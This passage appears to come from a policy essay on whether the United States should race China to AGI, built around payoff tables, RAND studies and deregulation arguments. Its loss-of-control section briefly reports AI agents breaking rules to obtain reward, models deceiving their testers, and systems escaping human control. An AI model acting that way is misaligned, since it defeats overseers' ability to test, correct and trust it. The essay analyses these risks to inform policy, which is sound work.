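Frazier and Rozenshtein think the United States spends far too little on the science of AI. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data, supported more than 600 projects in a two-year pilot. But Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a CNAS estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the resource. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for $32 billion in nonmilitary AI research by the 2026 fiscal year, and the government has spent about a tenth of that.

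They want Congress to put the research program into law and give NIST more money. They also propose three steps that Trump could take without Congress:

- Use section 708 of the Defense Production Act to help companies share safety methods and agree on when not to release a model. The law would give them a defense if anyone accused them of breaking antitrust rules.
- Rebuild CISA, which lost about a third of its staff to budget cuts.
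- Use section 705 of the same act to survey AI companies every three months about their most capable models, including those they use only internally.

The first proposal would provide what the Action Plan lacks, a condition for holding back. The third would help with undisclosed models.

In May 2026, when Order 14409 was still a plan, Frazier and Rozenshtein hoped it would mark a shift toward "dominating AI by understanding it". The order as issued sets up information sharing about software flaws and voluntary early access for officials to some models. It provides no new money for interpretability or control research.

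Their argument is strong where safety makes AI more useful. A hospital has no use for a model that invents test results, so a developer that fixes the problem gains customers. The argument is weaker where safety takes time and the customer wouldn't notice it. If a company needed six more months to make sure an agent wouldn't deceive its supervisors, a rival could sell a similar agent in the meantime. Section 708 is meant to ease this pressure, but an agreement would cover only the companies that joined it, and Chinese developers are unlikely to be among them.

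## Is racing for dominance in the US interest?

Racing to AGI makes sense for the United States if the first country to build it could overpower all the others and China would race no matter what. Nobody has shown that either is true, and a race would create dangers for the winner as well as the loser. On current evidence, giving up safety measures for speed is probably not worth the risk, although the United States can still have good reasons to want a lead.

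Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there first. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. US policy only partly fits this description. Officials have removed rules and restricted chip exports, but Rendall and colleagues point out that they have also repeatedly loosened the chip controls, which a government set on racing would be unlikely to do.

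### The four assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for it in a form that its supporters could accept. It rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- AGI gives the country that controls it a decisive strategic advantage over countries without it.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
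- Some other country is racing or is likely to start.

The assumption about timing is the least controversial. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that more recent forecasts give a much earlier date.

AGI is assumed to offer a decisive advantage because it could do most kinds of work, so a country with enough of it could speed up its economy and science, then turn the results into military power. Supporters of racing mostly fear that an authoritarian government would use this power to dominate the world permanently. But any rival with such an advantage would be a grave threat to the US, so the case for racing doesn't require American rule to be better for humanity.

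This case supports only one meaning of AI dominance, the decisive strategic advantage. It gives no reason to take large risks for market share.

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, made a shorter version of the case. On September 30, 2026, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that it would be unwise to back away while other countries went ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A few days later he told the Wall Street Journal that not being first "increases the identified, and unidentified, risks", particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the government deal with those risks (The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026)).

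Clayton's argument works well for hacking. If American companies get the best hacking model first, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an enemy has anything as good. The argument works less well for loss of control, because the first country to build a system that might escape is the first to face that danger, with nobody else's experience to learn from.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to that problem in 2024. He argued that racing now would let the United States be more cautious later, because a "healthy lead" would allow it to slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on safety.

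### Why racing looks like the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how the four assumptions lead to a race. This version replaces their two unnamed competitors with the United States and China. Higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

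If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it a *dominant strategy*. China has the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, even though each would get 3 if both held back.

According to a popular argument, Americans would like to stop building AI but can't, because someone else would build it anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma* in this argument. Promises don't solve such a dilemma, because an American government that believed a Chinese promise to hold back would still gain by racing.

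### When trust decides

The table leaves out the risk that AI built in a hurry could cause a disaster that hurts everyone. To illustrate that risk, the next table subtracts 1.5 from each country's score if one of them races, and 3 from each if both do. These amounts are examples, not estimates, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers only rank the outcomes from best to worst.

| | China holds back | China races |
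|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US −1.5, China 2.5 |
| **US races** | US 2.5, China −1.5 | US −1, China −1 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back (3) than by racing (2.5). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (−1) than by holding back (−1.5). Each country therefore has to guess what the other will do, a situation game theorists call a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt. A believable promise to hold back is very useful, since neither country gains by breaking it.

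If the numbers represent real gains and losses, and *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2.5*p* − (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

Small changes to the numbers can change the answer:

- **Less danger.** If the charges were 0.5 and 1, racing would be best in every case again.
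- **More danger from a second racer.** If the charge when both race were 4, each would end up with −2. Being left behind would be less bad, at −1.5, so holding back would always be best.
- **A softer defeat.** If being left behind were worth 1 before the charge instead of 0, the country that held back would end up with −0.5. That beats the −1 from joining the race, so holding back would again always be best.

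The last case gives the United States an option that doesn't depend on China. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy of resilience, which would make losing less terrible and restraint therefore less risky.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, but for different reasons. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because of the dangers, and from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone, because it may not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back, because cooperation would make AI safer and reduce the risk of war.

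Their conclusion depends on that increase. Without it, a country whose rival held back would get 3 either way, and a country whose rival raced would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing would never be worse and would sometimes be better. The conclusion therefore holds only if the United States and China can cooperate in ways that are worth a great deal to both. They think inspections and penalties could make this possible, but acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a country that thinks it is about to win.

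*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already called the situation a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing also make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments care most about survival, then rivals have a strong reason to stop the leader by force. A supporter of racing can't easily reply that rivals won't take superintelligence seriously, because the case for racing assumes that they do.

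Researchers at RAND got a less one-sided result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. One country builds AGI, and the other still gains something by adopting it later. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of rushing, both countries tend to speed up. If the risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

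In the model by Abraham and colleagues, governments act on the risk they perceive. Two governments that underestimated the danger would race even if holding back were better for both. Research that measured the danger could therefore change the outcome without a treaty, if both governments believed the results.

### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The strongest argument that racing is in the US interest is based on intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the country with the best systems would improve them fastest, so its lead would keep growing. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be decisive, because in that time AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it. He expected the winner to have superhuman hacking abilities, billions of drones and enough interceptors to stop a nuclear attack.

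The current American lead is about a few months, so if he is right, the United States could already be close enough to make racing worthwhile. But it would face several obstacles in turning a better model into power over China.

In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI won't allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can build decoys, move its weapons at random, keep command systems off any network and add other ways of delivering warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike under real conditions.

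Destroying every launcher would be difficult even if each strike were very likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 300 launchers and an American attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and on average three would survive. An attacker could do better by disabling the command system that controls all the launchers, which is why supporters of the decisive-advantage view emphasize hacking. Fearon's point about keeping systems off networks is a response to this argument.

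The best reply to Fearon is that superintelligence might find a method that no human has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, and point out that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Their warning against certainty is fair, but it doesn't show that such a method exists, and a government that counted on one would be risking its cities.

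A lead also disappears if a rival steals the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by a powerful state. They put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 and thought that reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months.

Clayton agrees that the threat is real. In October 2026 he said commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He cited the case of an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though he didn't say a foreign state was behind it. The employee has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

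Even if China stole an American model, the United States would still have an advantage, because models need chips to run on and it has far more of them. If AGI works like a workforce, the United States could run a much larger one using the same model. This is a better argument for keeping the lead in compute than for releasing models quickly.

**Armies adopt new technology slowly.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, affected military power. On their view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. An AI might design a superb drone quickly, but factories would still have to build it in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

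A decisive advantage may therefore require a very long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. So a country could win the race to AGI without gaining power over a rival that arrives a few months later.

An *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could take a country from level 15 to level 30 before its rivals reacted. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly the returns to AI research diminish, which researchers disagree about. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterward. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind, but the prediction could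 still prove right because it was about later generations of models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another answer, which holds even if an intelligence explosion is likely. A country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and it would be most likely to lose control in a very fast explosion, which is also the scenario that offers the largest advantage.

### The danger of being overtaken

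Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) name three dangers of a race: being overtaken, war and loss of control. They first point out that only one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A race also favors the competitor most willing to ignore safety, which might not be the United States, and the country has no reason to want to be.

Supporters of racing reply, with good reason, that if China races and the United States doesn't, the United States is even more likely to be overtaken. The United States would also start the race as the favorite because it leads in chips and investment.

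This reply assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, so racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They decline to say what the United States should do if it were certain that China would race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. China's government doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but American officials have given it reasons to start. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

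Whether racing serves the US interest depends on how Beijing would respond to American restraint, which is unknown. China might slow down too, or it might use the time to catch up. Outsiders can't settle this by reading Chinese speeches. The United States could learn more by offering a small, checkable limit, such as joint testing of models before release, and seeing whether China kept to it. If China didn't, the United States would lose little.

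### The danger of war

A race could lead to war even if neither country wanted one. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* draws on a 1995 article by Fearon on why rational governments fight when a negotiated deal would leave both sides better off. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to bluff. Another is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal.

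Delaney thinks the commitment problem is especially serious for superintelligence. Suppose the United States is six months from building it and promises never to use it against China. China would have no way to enforce that promise once the United States had superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might decide to attack while they still could.

Rendall and colleagues add two more ways a race could lead to war. First, it would encourage armed forces to automate their decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might even tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate launch decisions, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Second, a race would raise tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

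Mazarr gives the best reply to fears of a preventive attack. He doubts that a government would ever have intelligence about a rival's AI reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A leader who attacked without being sure that the rival was close to superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe to prevent one that might never happen.

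In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a fast, transparent race would shorten it. But races are rarely both fast and transparent, because competitors hide their best ideas, so her argument supports transparency more than speed.

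Fearon's confidence about nuclear weapons doesn't remove this danger because, as Mueller argues in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe. It is unclear how much warning a government would get and how its leaders would interpret it.

### The danger of losing control

The third danger, which has no precedent in earlier arms races, is that AI far more capable than people could pursue goals nobody intended. The country that built it would then lose despite having beaten its rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that in the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite the 2026 investigations of OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

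Racing leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a race that doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it, so they would learn less about each one. Companies under pressure also move people and chips from safety to capability work.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models. Researchers can't be sure that a method that works on a weak model will work on a strong one, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. This is largely true, but it justifies building each generation of models, not rushing to the next before researchers have finished studying the current one. It also doesn't apply to political work that takes time, such as passing laws or negotiating with China.

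Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety is a more promising reply. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its newest model deceives the people testing it. Developers could pause development for four months to try to fix the problem and still be first. If the United States were level with China, they would not have that time.

A lead in AI can improve safety only if someone is willing and able to pause development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI's capabilities don't exceed what developers know how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to pass that limit, but the warning is useless if nobody can pause. Racing makes pausing harder because each pause seems to help the rival. US policy hasn't set any test result that would trigger a pause, so officials have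 not yet planned how to use a lead to make AI safer.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack before the United States finished and would then accept American terms. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they argue that an American monopoly could give a would-be dictator at home the same opportunity. Katzke and Futerman likewise count damage to liberal democracy among the main risks of a race.

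The hardest objection for opponents of racing to answer is that American caution alone wouldn't protect Americans from a careless Chinese laboratory. Sharing safety methods would help, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

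Nobody knows how hard it is to keep advanced AI under control. If it is easy, racing would reduce safety only slightly, and Aschenbrenner's lead of a few months might be plenty. But if it takes ten years of research, the United States could not plausibly build a long enough lead.

### Does removing safety rules help win?

People who argue for racing usually argue against regulation too. The law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule. Trump's order against state AI laws relies on similar reasoning. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this reasoning holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

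Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing tests on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models almost vanished between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 on a mathematics test, and from 17.5 to 0.3 on a general knowledge test. Such gaps also shrink when the best models approach full marks, so the real change was smaller than these figures imply.

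Abiri's evidence that rules needn't slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, a program that let financial companies test new products under supervision cut average approval time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, but not that it is faster than no review, which is what many American AI developers would compare it with.

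Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. Abiri uses this example to show that China regulates AI too, which is a strong answer to the claim that American companies face unregulated rivals. But the example also counts against Abiri's argument, because by many estimates a six-month delay for an American model would use up the whole US lead. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

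On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the short term, biological weapons in the medium term and uncontrolled AGI in the long term. American rules don't bind Chinese developers, but American companies usually develop new abilities first and others then copy them. A safeguard on the most advanced American models can therefore delay a dangerous ability everywhere, at least until someone else develops it independently.

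Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The argument over regulation therefore depends on whether a short lead can give lasting power, and a government may not learn this until it is too late to change its policy.

The government could measure much sooner how much time safety rules take. Reporting an accident takes a company hours. Outside testers can examine a model while its developer is still preparing the release. Better protection against theft may slow researchers a little, but it also protects the US lead. A mandatory halt would cause a much longer delay, and only a measure of that kind forces a real choice between safety and being first.
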